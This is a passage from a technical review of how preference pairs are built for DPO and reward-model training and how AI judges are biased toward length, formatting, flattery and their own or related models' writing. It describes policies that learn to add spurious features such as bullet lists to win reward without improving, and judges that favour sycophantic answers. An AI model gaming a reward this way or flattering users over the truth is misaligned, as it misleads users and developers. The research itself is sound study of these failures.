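When both answers come from the same policy, the sampling temperature is the main control over how much they differ. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature while training Gemma 2, Google's 9-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote the first four tokens and Gemma finished the answer. A trained preference model scored five such answers, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO.

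| Temperature | Score gap within pairs | Consistency with the policy | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

The consistency figure falls when an answer contains tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answers with another model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low temperature leaves too small a gap between the answers in a pair to learn from, and that a high temperature produces answers that depart too far from the policy.

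The gap and the consistency change steadily, but the win rates are weak evidence for a best temperature. They span only 1.8 percentage points, and a win rate near 71% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the samples closer to the policy's distribution, not further from it, because sampling at T = 1 follows the policy's own probabilities exactly. The consistency figure still falls because it measures how typical the tokens are.

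*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies an idea from search engines, which learn most from hard negatives, wrong results that look nearly right. A language model's mistakes are more plausible at low temperature. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics, the winner was always a correct solution. Training worked better when the losers were wrong solutions sampled at T = 0.7 than at T = 1, and it worked worst when they were unrelated text.

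On general prompts, with three rounds of DPO, lowering the sampling temperature helped until it reached about 1 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and about 0.9 for a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Below that, repeated answers were nearly identical and the trained models got worse. These thresholds depend on the training setup. Jin and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and trained on several of them at once. They tried temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and settled on 0.8 for the same Mistral model. With ten draws, the best and worst answers can differ clearly even if most are alike.

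Both studies used DPO and scored the answers with a trained preference model, so they are only indirect evidence about preference models trained on an AI judge's comparisons. DPO changes the probabilities of the answers in the pairs, so unlikely answers are a problem in themselves. A preference model only scores the answers, and it might benefit from a wider range than the policy usually produces. The negligible effect Kundu and colleagues found with AI labels comes from a single experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that the DPO findings apply to preference models.

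### Best against worst

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers to a prompt gives wide score gaps at any sampling temperature. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of four differ by 2.06. The wider gap makes the label more likely to be right. But a score reflects the judge's errors as well as the answer's quality, so this method selects answers partly for those errors.

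Write the score as s = q + b, where q is quality and b is bias, both measured from their averages. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, and that bias accounts for a fifth of the variance of the scores. The expected bias of an answer with score s is then

E[b | s] = s · Var(b)/(Var(q) + Var(b)) = 0.2 s

A fifth of every gap is therefore bias, however the developer selects the pair. For the best and worst of four responses, that is 0.41 of the gap's 2.06 standard deviations. As the number of responses, n, grows, the amount of bias increases but its share of the gap stays the same.

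| Pair | Average gap | Part due to bias | Winner is better in quality | Winner has more of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 1.13 | 0.23 | 85% | 65% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 2.06 | 0.41 | 97% | 76% |
| Best and worst of 200 | 5.49 | 1.10 | over 99.9% | 97% |

Wider selection reduces the number of labels that favor the worse answer, as intended, but it also makes the biased feature a more reliable sign of the winner. If the bias favors confident wording, for example, a preference model that used only confidence would predict 97% of the labels in the last row, so training would give it little reason to learn about quality. West-of-N adds another risk because the preference model trains on pairs it selected itself, which carries its bias directly into its next training set.

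The normal distribution is also an optimistic assumption. Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives one answer in a hundred a score far below all the others, regardless of quality. A set of four answers would contain at least one such error 4% of the time, and a set of 200 would contain one 87% of the time. Choosing the lowest-scored of 200 answers would then usually select a mis-scored one.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more answers per prompt brought no steady improvement, and in most cases the models eventually got worse. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt at T = 0.8, scored them with a trained preference model, and used the best and worst to train four models with DPO. Developers commonly expect more samples to help, on the intuition that a larger N gives a chosen answer that is better in absolute terms (*Reward Learning from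 Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026).

To find better pairs, the researchers marked seven points among each prompt's 200 scores: the lowest, the highest, the average, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the average. They trained each of the four models on all 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from a chosen answer two standard deviations above the average and a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than the usual method. Pairs with small score gaps did much worse. When the chosen answer stayed the same but the rejected one was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was 34.6%.

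A wide gap in scores therefore helps, but the lowest-scoring answer isn't the best one to reject. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Scoring errors like the one in the example above would have the same effect, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Their practical recipe uses the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all n as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the average. For normally distributed scores, however, it lies on average only 1.16 standard deviations below, so the recipe may work because it avoids extreme losers, not because it hits a particular point. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports several tests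 in which DPO did better with two random answers out of six than with the best and worst of the six.

These results again come from DPO and a trained scorer. Shen and colleagues did train preference models, and found that best-against-worst pairs beat ordinary draws on average on all three tasks. They didn't vary the number of samples up to 200, so their test doesn't show whether the same decline occurs with preference models.

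### The policy's own answers or another model's

For DPO, the evidence still mostly favors on-policy pairs, even though a pool of models offers better answers than any amount of selection from a weak policy can. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on its own answers, it reached a win rate of 68.4%. Training it instead on answers from Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model whose answers scored higher, gave 65.8%. Answers from Athene 70B, another large model, gave only 57.2%.

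In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM learned from pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B. Its gains over the baseline were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. When trained on its own answers, EuroLLM had come out ahead in 10 of 14 settings.

One exception is a Mistral model that Wang and colleagues also trained, which had little prior training as an assistant and learned more from Qwen's answers than from its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) offers the explanation that a model benefits most from diverse answers until it has absorbed the preferences, and from good answers after that. If so, a developer would want to move from mixed sources to the policy's own answers as training goes on.

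Wang and colleagues compromised by borrowing only the opening of an answer. In their main experiment, Gemma continued from a few tokens written by Qwen, and its win rate rose to 71.9%, higher than with complete answers from either model. In one example, Gemma refuses to describe a specific event when it writes the whole answer, but tells the story when the answer already begins with "A few years ago".

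*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a method that takes less work than labeling new pairs whenever the policy changes. The developer generates one batch from the current policy before training starts and mixes it with existing pairs from other models.

Preference models also need to be trained on the policy's answers, since those are what they will score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests this fairly directly. The researchers trained judges to serve as reward models, using answers from a weaker model, a stronger one, or the policy itself. Every judge got better at assessing new answers from the source it had trained on. But the judges trained on other models' answers did not improve results on the final task, possibly because their skill didn't carry over to the policy's answers.

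A good score on a fixed test set can therefore be misleading, even before the policy has changed enough to make a preference model outdated. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies judges that label fresh pairs throughout training, notes that agreement with the labels on the existing stories in its test set doesn't establish that a judge's preferences are reliable on the answers a policy writes later.

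### Which answer won, but not why

The two answers in a pair differ in many features, and the label doesn't identify which one decided the judge's choice. The preference model has to infer this from what winning answers have in common. Confounding can therefore lead the model to reward a feature because it often occurs alongside quality, even if the judge ignored that feature.

Suppose that 80% of answers with a bullet list are good and 40% of the others are. The judge looks only at quality and splits ties evenly. In a pair with one answer of each kind, there are three possibilities:

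| Outcome | Probability | List answer's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list answer is good | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only the other answer is good | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Both are good or both are bad | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The list answer wins 70% of these comparisons, although the judge has no preference for lists. A preference model that measured quality perfectly could predict every label from quality alone, so it would give lists no bonus. A model that used only format would give them a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

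Real preference models fall in between. Suppose the model correctly classifies an answer as good or bad 75% of the time. When it classifies both answers in a mixed pair as good, the list answer still wins 63% of the time, because it is more likely to actually be good. When it classifies both as bad, the list answer wins 69% of the time. Adding between 0.5 and 0.8 points for the list therefore makes the model's predictions more accurate. The worse a preference model is at judging quality, the more it relies on such clues. This is a serious problem on difficult questions, where a correct proof and a wrong one may look much the same but formatting is always easy to see.

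A better judge won't remove the bonus, because every label in this example is already correct or a genuine tie. The error comes from how the pairs are drawn, together with the preference model's limited ability to detect quality.

Reinforcement learning can then make the policy produce this clue more often. If lists make up 20% of the reference model's answers, a bonus of 0.85 at β = 0.5 raises their share to 58%. This need not be harmful at first. If the policy only gave more of the list answers it already wrote, 80% of them would still be good, and the overall share of good answers would rise from 48% to 63%. But the policy can also learn to add bullet points to answers that are no better than before. The preference model would give these the same bonus, while the share of good answers stayed at 48%. It would also give the bonus to a list in a letter of condolence if it had learned from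 how-to questions that lists win. In a paper at ICML 2026, Hahm and colleagues report experiments in which training amplified a bias of this kind.

Some ways of making pairs inherently confound quality with other traits. If a strong model's response always wins over a weak model's, the preference model learns to reward anything that distinguishes the strong model's style, including its usual greeting. Drawing responses from a pool of models causes a milder form of the same problem, and a judge related to one of the models may also favor that model's answers. With opposed prompts, the word "harmful" might make responses ruder, shorter or more likely to contain exclamation marks, and the preference model would learn to penalize all of these together.

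Length is the clearest measured example. Shen and colleagues found that winners in their question-answering data tended to be longer than losers, both with opposed prompts and with their own method. A deliberately worse answer often leaves something out, as the tow-truck summary did, so the preference model can learn that short answers are bad when the fault was a missing fact. Winners also tended to be longer in the original data, so some of this association may reflect real differences in quality.

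Sampling both responses from a single policy avoids confounding from differences between sources, since the same model produces both under the same instructions. The confounding in the list example can still occur, because it only requires that a model's better answers also tend to contain lists.

### Matched pairs and varied sources

One remedy is to pair answers that share the suspect feature. The developer compares lists with lists and plain answers with plain answers, and drops the mixed pairs. If lists make up 20% of answers, 68% of random pairs remain, but only 6% of those contain two lists. The bonus for lists cancels within each remaining pair, so the labels no longer train the preference model to reward lists. But they don't train it to ignore list formatting either, so it may keep any preference it had from earlier training.

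A developer can teach a preference model that lists have no value in themselves by presenting the same content with and without bullet points and labeling the pair a tie. The tie should be set by rule, not left to the judge. If the judge likes lists and gives the bulleted version a 60% chance of being better, the preference model learns a bonus of 0.41 for formatting alone. Such pairs are therefore useful for measuring a judge's bias, but the judge's labels on them are poor training data. A forced tie can also be wrong, because a numbered list may be better for content such as assembly instructions, and the preference model would learn to ignore that.

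Yang and colleagues advise matching the two opposed prompts before any answers are generated, by wording them as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ in little besides the intended quality. They found this more worthwhile than making the prompts as opposed as possible. The answers still differed in length, however, so matching the prompts doesn't guarantee matched answers. Shen and colleagues go further by rewriting a complete answer, which tends to preserve more of its content and style.

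The other remedy is to vary the sources so that the feature no longer correlates with quality. Suppose the developer adds answers from a second model that writes lists equally often, but whose answers are good 60% of the time in either format. In the combined data, 70% of list answers and 50% of the others are good. List answers then win 60% of mixed comparisons instead of 70%, and the bonus for format alone falls from 0.85 to 0.41. A second model whose plain answers were better than its lists could remove the bonus entirely.

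Such a model may be hard to find. Developers train many models on similar text and often on each other's answers, so a new source may well have the same habits as the old one, in which case adding it changes nothing. If the new source's answers are much better or worse than the old one's, their style becomes a new clue to which answer wins. Answers from other models also make the data less like what the policy writes, with the drawbacks described above.

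Both remedies work only for features that the developer has thought of. Pairs matched on their use of lists can still differ in length, and pairs matched on both can still differ in tone. Each added condition also leaves fewer usable pairs. A developer who can write a second version of an answer on demand can create matched pairs instead of waiting for them to occur, but someone still has to notice that the preference model is rewarding a feature before they can write pairs to correct it.

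## Judges that favour length, style, agreement or their own writing (2023 to 2026)

Researchers have listed features that a judge or preference model might reward undeservedly and tested them one by one. The features that matter for training are those visible in the answer itself. A preference model is not given an answer's position in the judge's prompt, but it can learn to reward answers for being long, neatly laid out or flattering.

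*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve biases into four groups. Seven concern the surface of the answer: its length, its formatting, how confident or emotional it sounds, and whether it cites authorities, flatters the user or contains specific-sounding detail. Two come from the text around the answers, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer the second one. The rest are position bias and reactions to a writer's stated gender or race. The judge's own instructions can also bias it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found that a small judge accepted far too many answers when three of its four worked examples ended in acceptance.

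Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from ordinary error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36 because the judge can't do the arithmetic. They treat a verdict as depending on the quality Q of the answers, irrelevant features Z and the surrounding context C. A judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically changes the verdict while Q stays the same. Someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. In one of their test cases, a user writes "I want to argue with you". Adding headings and structure, which were supposed to be irrelevant, made the worse answer the better one by turning it into a useful guide to debating.

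### Length and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, reported that AI judges favor longer answers regardless of quality. Two groups responded in 2024. Dubois and colleagues added a length correction to AlpacaEval, the test behind many of the win rates in the previous section. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, whose hardest pairs match a plain answer with a worse one that looks better.

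*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) on these hard pairs, showing each pair in both orders. On average the judges agreed with the human label 46% of the time, although the median judge reached 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80% on the hard pairs. Length can't be the only thing that misled the judges, because they scored 48% on a subset with balanced lengths.

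The answers in an LLMBar pair differ in many ways at once. To change one feature at a time, Zhou and colleagues took pairs that people had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers. It weakened the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped every pair where it disagreed with the original human preference. For each judge and preference model, they counted how many originally correct verdicts became wrong after the rewrite.

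| Model | Length | Formatting | Flattery | Net loss of accuracy, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 21.5 points |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (preference model) | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | 14.2 points |
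| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (preference model) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 9.0 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (preference model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 1.5 points |

The first three columns overstate the bias, because an unsure judge changes some verdicts at random. Suppose a judge is reliably right about 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. Even a harmless rewrite would turn half of its lucky guesses into wrong answers, so 5.6% of its correct verdicts would flip without any bias. Half of its unlucky guesses would become right, so its accuracy would stay the same. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, therefore subtracts the verdicts that became right from those that became wrong. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118. For the best preference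 model in the table, the difference between losses and gains wasn't statistically significant. These counts combine all the biases, so we can't tell from them how much of Claude's 22% on formatting is noise.

The filtering may have hidden some bias. It kept 291 of the 500 pairs for length and 304 of the 500 for formatting. If Gemini 2.5 Pro favours long answers, it will have removed some of the pairs most likely to reveal that preference in other judges. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97, but they could see which answer the original raters had chosen, and this may have influenced them.

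The results for preference models matter most for training. The two Skywork models have the same number of parameters, but the newer one was about half as likely to be misled by formatting. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to larger and better-curated preference data. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs doesn't reveal these differences. The newer Skywork model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 were both about 83% accurate on those pairs, yet the rewrites overturned 11.4% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the Llama model's.

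A rewrite can also harm training without reversing a verdict, because reinforcement learning responds to the size of the score gap. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the average gap between the better and the worse answer shrank from 1.44 to 0.92. If a developer used these scores unscaled with β = 0.1, a shift of 0.52 would multiply the optimal policy's odds between two answers by about 180. This is only a calculation, since Zhou and colleagues didn't train a policy. They tested finished preference models, so the biases could have come from AI labels, human labels or the underlying language model.

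Race had the second-largest average effect on the preference models, after formatting. When the better answer began with a statement such as "I am black", the seven preference models reversed between 18% and 55% of their correct verdicts. For gender, the range was 15% to 35%. However, a preference model might give a lower score to an answer that opens with any irrelevant personal statement, because such an opening is odd. Comparing these results with those for a neutral opening such as "I am left-handed" would show whether the mention of race or gender has an effect of its own.

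Whether human raters also favour longer answers seems to depend on the task. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier to predict human preferences from the lengths of the answers alone. It was right 62% of the time on MT-Bench and 59% on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. On the human comparisons that Bai, Jones and colleagues published, it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues' length correction also mattered far more for summaries than for helpfulness.

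None of these figures separates a preference for length from cases where the longer answer is better. A direct test would show people Zhou and colleagues' rewritten pairs and ask which answer they prefer. The two students who checked the pairs were told never to count the added feature as a reason, so their answers are evidence about quality, not preference. There is even less evidence about formatting.

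### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic answer agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of the truth. If a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, a sycophantic model tells them they are absolutely correct. A judge has a sycophancy bias if it prefers such answers to more accurate ones.

In Zhou and colleagues' test, flattery misled the stronger general-purpose judges less often than length did. It overturned 8% to 15% of their correct verdicts, and 10% to 21% for the seven preference models. The rates were much higher for three older models trained specifically as judges, at 39% for JudgeLM, 45% for Prometheus and 50% for Auto-J. These figures may be somewhat low, because the human checkers found clear flattery in only 13 of the 16 rewritten pairs sampled for this bias.

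The test mostly adds agreeable wording to an answer that was already worse, without changing its content. It therefore gives little evidence about the more harmful case, in which one answer corrects a user's mistake and the other endorses it. The judge's choice in that case depends partly on whether it can identify the correct answer. Suppose the judge gives an answer a bonus of 0.5 in log-odds for agreeing with the user. If it would otherwise give the correct answer a 95% chance of being better, the bonus lowers this to 92%, and the judge still prefers the correct answer. If it would otherwise give the correct answer 60%, the bonus lowers this to 48%, and the judge prefers the wrong one. The same small bias would thus cause most of its errors on questions that are hard for the judge, where a developer is also least likely to notice them.

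Human labels also pass on a bias towards flattery, so replacing human raters with an AI judge may neither introduce the bias nor remove it. Zhou and colleagues showed this bias in labels and in preference models. The closest evidence for it in trained policies so far in this history is that Constitutional AI's policies overused comforting phrases, but no one traced those phrases back to the labels.

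### Whether judges favor their own answers

In April 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler cause, arguing that judges favor text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it.

The two explanations have different consequences for training. If both answers in a pair come from the same policy, a judge that recognizes an author would not favor either one on that basis, but a judge that favors familiar text would still choose the more familiar one. Suppose this second judge adds c times the log-probability it assigns to an answer to that answer's reward. The optimal policy then multiplies each answer's probability by the judge's probability for it, raised to the power c/β. Training would pull the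 policy toward the judge's way of writing, even though the judge had written none of the answers.

One objection to findings of self-preference is that a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues' *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that much of the self-preference in stronger models reflects better answers. Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality, particularly on harder questions.

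Having several models judge each other's answers can separate quality from favoritism. Let a be a judge's general generosity, q the quality of a writer's answers and s the bonus that a judge gives to its own. Two models, A and B, each score both sets of answers:

A's score for A = a_A + q_A + s, and A's score for B = a_A + q_B

B's score for A = a_B + q_A, and B's score for B = a_B + q_B + s

Subtracting one model's score from the other's within each judge removes that judge's generosity. A's answers lead B's by q_A − q_B + s in judge A's scores and by q_A − q_B − s in judge B's, so the two leads differ by 2s. If A's answers lead by 2.0 points in judge A's scores and by 0.8 points in judge B's, the self-preference s is 0.6 points and the difference in quality, q_A − q_B, is 1.4.

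Chae and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea applied a statistical version of this calculation to ten models from 2025 and 2026. To remove writing style from the task, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

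Before correction, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than others'. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own selections significantly lower than others'. After the correction for quality and generosity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection the same few scores.

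A version of the analysis that allowed each judge its own self-preference also found no significant average effect, but the effects varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points depending on the criterion. A developer typically uses one judge, whose self-preference may be above or below the average. The calculation also uses the other judges to define quality, so if all ten models share a taste for a certain kind of story, it will count that taste as quality.

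Removing style also removed the main cue a model might use to recognize its own writing, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their task made self-recognition harder. The result is therefore good evidence that judges don't favor their own choice of content, but much weaker evidence that they don't favor their own ordinary answers.

### What an authorship label does

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, but half of the time this was false. They used only the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model" instead of model names, because Saraf and colleagues had earlier found that the label "Claude" raised ratings and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

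The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had earlier rated nearly the same. On average, judges rated selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "your own" than when they were labelled "another model". All ten judges showed this effect, and it was about the same whether or not the label was true. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges rated selections higher when labelled "your own" and lower when labelled "another model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "another model".

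The researchers matched the selections on the judge's own earlier ratings, which removed any self-preference based on content. The second experiment therefore tests the effect of labels and doesn't add to the evidence on whether judges favour the content of their own writing.

The effect also appeared with ordinary text. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points and novelty ratings by 0.24, but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12, which suggests that judges don't simply favour everything labelled as their own.

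The researchers measured effects on ratings but did not train a preference model or a policy on those ratings. When judges compare answers to produce training data, they usually see two anonymous answers, so no authorship label can influence them. The risk is greater when a model knowingly reviews its own work. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Xu and colleagues that self-preference grows when a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answers.

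Self-preference is the one bias here that an AI judge would add to the labels rather than share with people, because human raters seldom wrote the answers they compare and a pool of many raters has no single style to favor. The best recent measurement suggests that this bias is small on average.

### Judges related to the writer

A judge may also favor models related to it. Preference leakage, a term from 2025, is contamination that occurs when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. The two may be the same model or come from the same family, or one may have learned from the other. A policy trained on that data picks up the related model's habits, and the judge may then reward them.

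Leakage can distort both the labels and the final test. Suppose a developer trains a policy on answers written by the judge's sister model, and the judge gives their shared style a bonus of 0.3. The policy would win 57% of comparisons against an equally good competitor. If the same judge also scores the final test, the developer will mistake this advantage for real progress. Sharma and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 has the same ambiguity. The subtraction that isolates self-preference can also isolate leakage if the judge's own answers are replaced with those of a related policy, but at least one unrelated judge must score the same answers.

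There is some recent evidence that a judge's assessments depend on whether an answer comes from its own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) compared the stated confidence of Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model, with people's choices. It grouped the comparisons by whether either answer came from the judge's family, and found systematic errors that a correction could reduce by a median of 46%. But its measure records the size of an error and not its direction, so a judge that undervalued answers from its own family would score the same as one that favored them. The errors may also have nothing to do with the judge recognizing its family's writing, for instance if it misjudges the quality of certain models.

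Zhou and colleagues made training data by having GPT-4o write deliberately flawed answers, then check that these were worse than the originals. To test for favoritism, they repeated the check with a Qwen model, which agreed with GPT-4o in 83.7% of cases. They took this as evidence that using GPT-4o for both steps mattered little. But GPT-4o had passed 88% of the cases, and two checkers that each passed 88% at random would agree 79% of the time. The observed agreement is only slightly higher, so it doesn't rule out favoritism.

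### Simple remedies

Leaving out authorship labels takes no extra effort, and asking the judge to ignore irrelevant features takes little. In an experiment with six judges and four benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that an instruction to ignore length and position raised average agreement with people from 56.8% to 61.7%. Averaging the verdicts over both answer orders gave 60.0%.

Length control, the method Dubois and colleagues applied to AlpacaEval, needs no further calls to the judge and no human labels. It fits a model of the judge's choices in which length has its own term:

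log-odds that A beats B = g + c · (length of A − length of B)

Setting the length difference to zero leaves g, the preference the judge would supposedly have if both answers were equally long. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 69% chance of being better, A is 100 words longer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Subtracting that 0.5 lowers A's chance to 57%. Developers have mostly used this correction on test results, but they could apply it to training labels too.

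Length control, like Lee and colleagues' correction, also removes credit that a longer answer deserves for containing more. This may explain its limited success in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, which tested standard methods on five sets of human comparisons. None of them, including length control, reduced the judge's length-related errors by more than a median of 22%. The paper measured errors against human choices, which also depend on length.

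Rewriting answers to hide who wrote them takes at least one more model call per answer and can change their quality. In principle, a developer could show the judge rewritten answers and then train the preference model on the originals, so that the model doesn't learn the rewriter's style. But if one answer was better because it was more clearly written, a uniform style would erase that difference. The research-proposal experiment used such rewriting only as a precaution. Measuring its effect would require the same judges to score the same proposals before and after rewriting.

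Using a judge from another model family removes the direct relationship between judge and writer, but it does less to address length bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram extracted the internal activity pattern for length from one judge and found that it also shifted a different judge's scores, so the models represent this bias in similar ways. The choice of family is also limited in practice because many developers train on answers from the same few leading models.

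### Training the bias out

Two projects in 2026 trained judges to resist irrelevant features. Zhou and colleagues added new losing answers to ordinary comparisons. GPT-4o wrote them to look plausible and contain a subtle mistake, with one feature such as length or confident wording strongly emphasized. For preference models, the researchers used a loss that compares the winner with all the losers at once:

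L = −log [exp(s_w/τ) / (exp(s_w/τ) + Σ_l exp(s_l/τ))]

Here s_w is the winner's score, the sum runs over the losers, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. With one loser and τ = 1, this is the hard-label loss for an ordinary pair.

For a preference model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the training reduced the share of correct verdicts that the rewrites overturned from 31.2% to 9.3%. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.2% on the unaltered pairs and from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions, but rose slightly on three other tests. Similar training for a judge that writes out its reasoning reduced the overturned share from 26.9% to 10.8%, though about two fifths of that improvement also occurred without the specially written answers.

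The new preference model may have overcorrected. It was right on 83.7% of the altered pairs but only 77.2% of the same pairs before alteration. If it had only learned to ignore the added features, the two figures should have been about equal. Every specially written answer in its training data was the rejected answer in its pair, so the model could lower its loss by treating citations, headings or confident wording as signs of a bad answer. Part of the difference may instead come from Gemini's filtering, which kept only altered pairs that a strong judge still got right. If the model did overcorrect, a policy trained against it would learn to avoid headings and citations even where they help. Adding some preferred answers with the same features to the training data would remove the link between those features and rejection.

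Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained judges on versions of the same comparison that differ in answer order, length or format, so that these changes would stop affecting the verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of a standard test set, up from 69.6% for the model they started from. Without the training stage aimed at bias, agreement was 75.7%, so debiasing didn't reduce agreement on this test, but most of the improvement came from the other stages. Neither project reports training a policy with its debiased judge or preference model, so neither shows that a policy would learn fewer bad habits.

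### Correcting the judge's confidence

Multicalibration adjusts the judge's probabilities after it has compared the answers, without changing the judge itself. An ordinary calibration curve applies the same correction to all comparisons, whereas multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within many groups at once, such as pairs in which the first answer is much longer or pairs in which one answer comes from the judge's own model family.

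Suppose a judge gives its preferred answer a 70% chance of being better in two groups of pairs. In the first group the preferred answer is the longer one, and in the second both answers are the same length. If people choose the judge's preferred answer 58% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, only the first group needs a correction. A soft label of 70% trains the preference model towards a score gap of 0.85 between the two answers, while a label of 58% trains it towards a gap of 0.32.

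*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* defines a judge's bias in a group as the largest average difference, across confidence levels, between its stated confidence and people's choices. The correction algorithm takes the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ in content. It searches for groups in which the judge is systematically wrong, so no one needs to name the biases in advance. The paper proves that this can work even if the summary doesn't identify the group, provided it captures the pattern of the judge's errors.

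The method reduced length-related errors by a median of 60% and family-related errors by 46%. The effect was largest on 73,900 comparisons of answers to safety-related prompts, where the length-related error fell to 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next best method, averaging over both orders. Telling the algorithm which answer was longer reduced length-related errors by about another third on average.

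Accuracy also rose, by 4.6 percentage points on average. When the corrected probabilities are accurate, a reversed verdict is more likely to be right than the original. For example, if the new winner's corrected probability is 60%, the new verdict will be right 60% of the time and the old one 40%.

The algorithm needs many human labels. On MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons, accuracy rose only from 80% to 81%, and family-related errors of 12% remained. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Other things being equal, the limit on a group's remaining bias grows with one over the square root of its share of comparisons, so it is five times looser for a group with a 1% share than for one with 25%. On the safety comparisons, the algorithm learned from about 59,000 human labels at a time. A developer with that many labels could train a preference model on them directly. The main experiments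 don't consider this option.

The method also treats human choices as correct, so bringing AI labels closer to them improves the labels only where people's judgments are a good standard. If people favor long answers for no good reason, a perfectly multicalibrated judge will favor them to the same degree. The main experiments don't train a preference model or policy on the labels.

### Reading the judge's internal states

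Mukherjee and Sitaram, at Microsoft Research, asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict might still contain the information needed for the right one. They ran each judge on comparisons, recorded its internal activations, and trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from those activations, without changing the judge.

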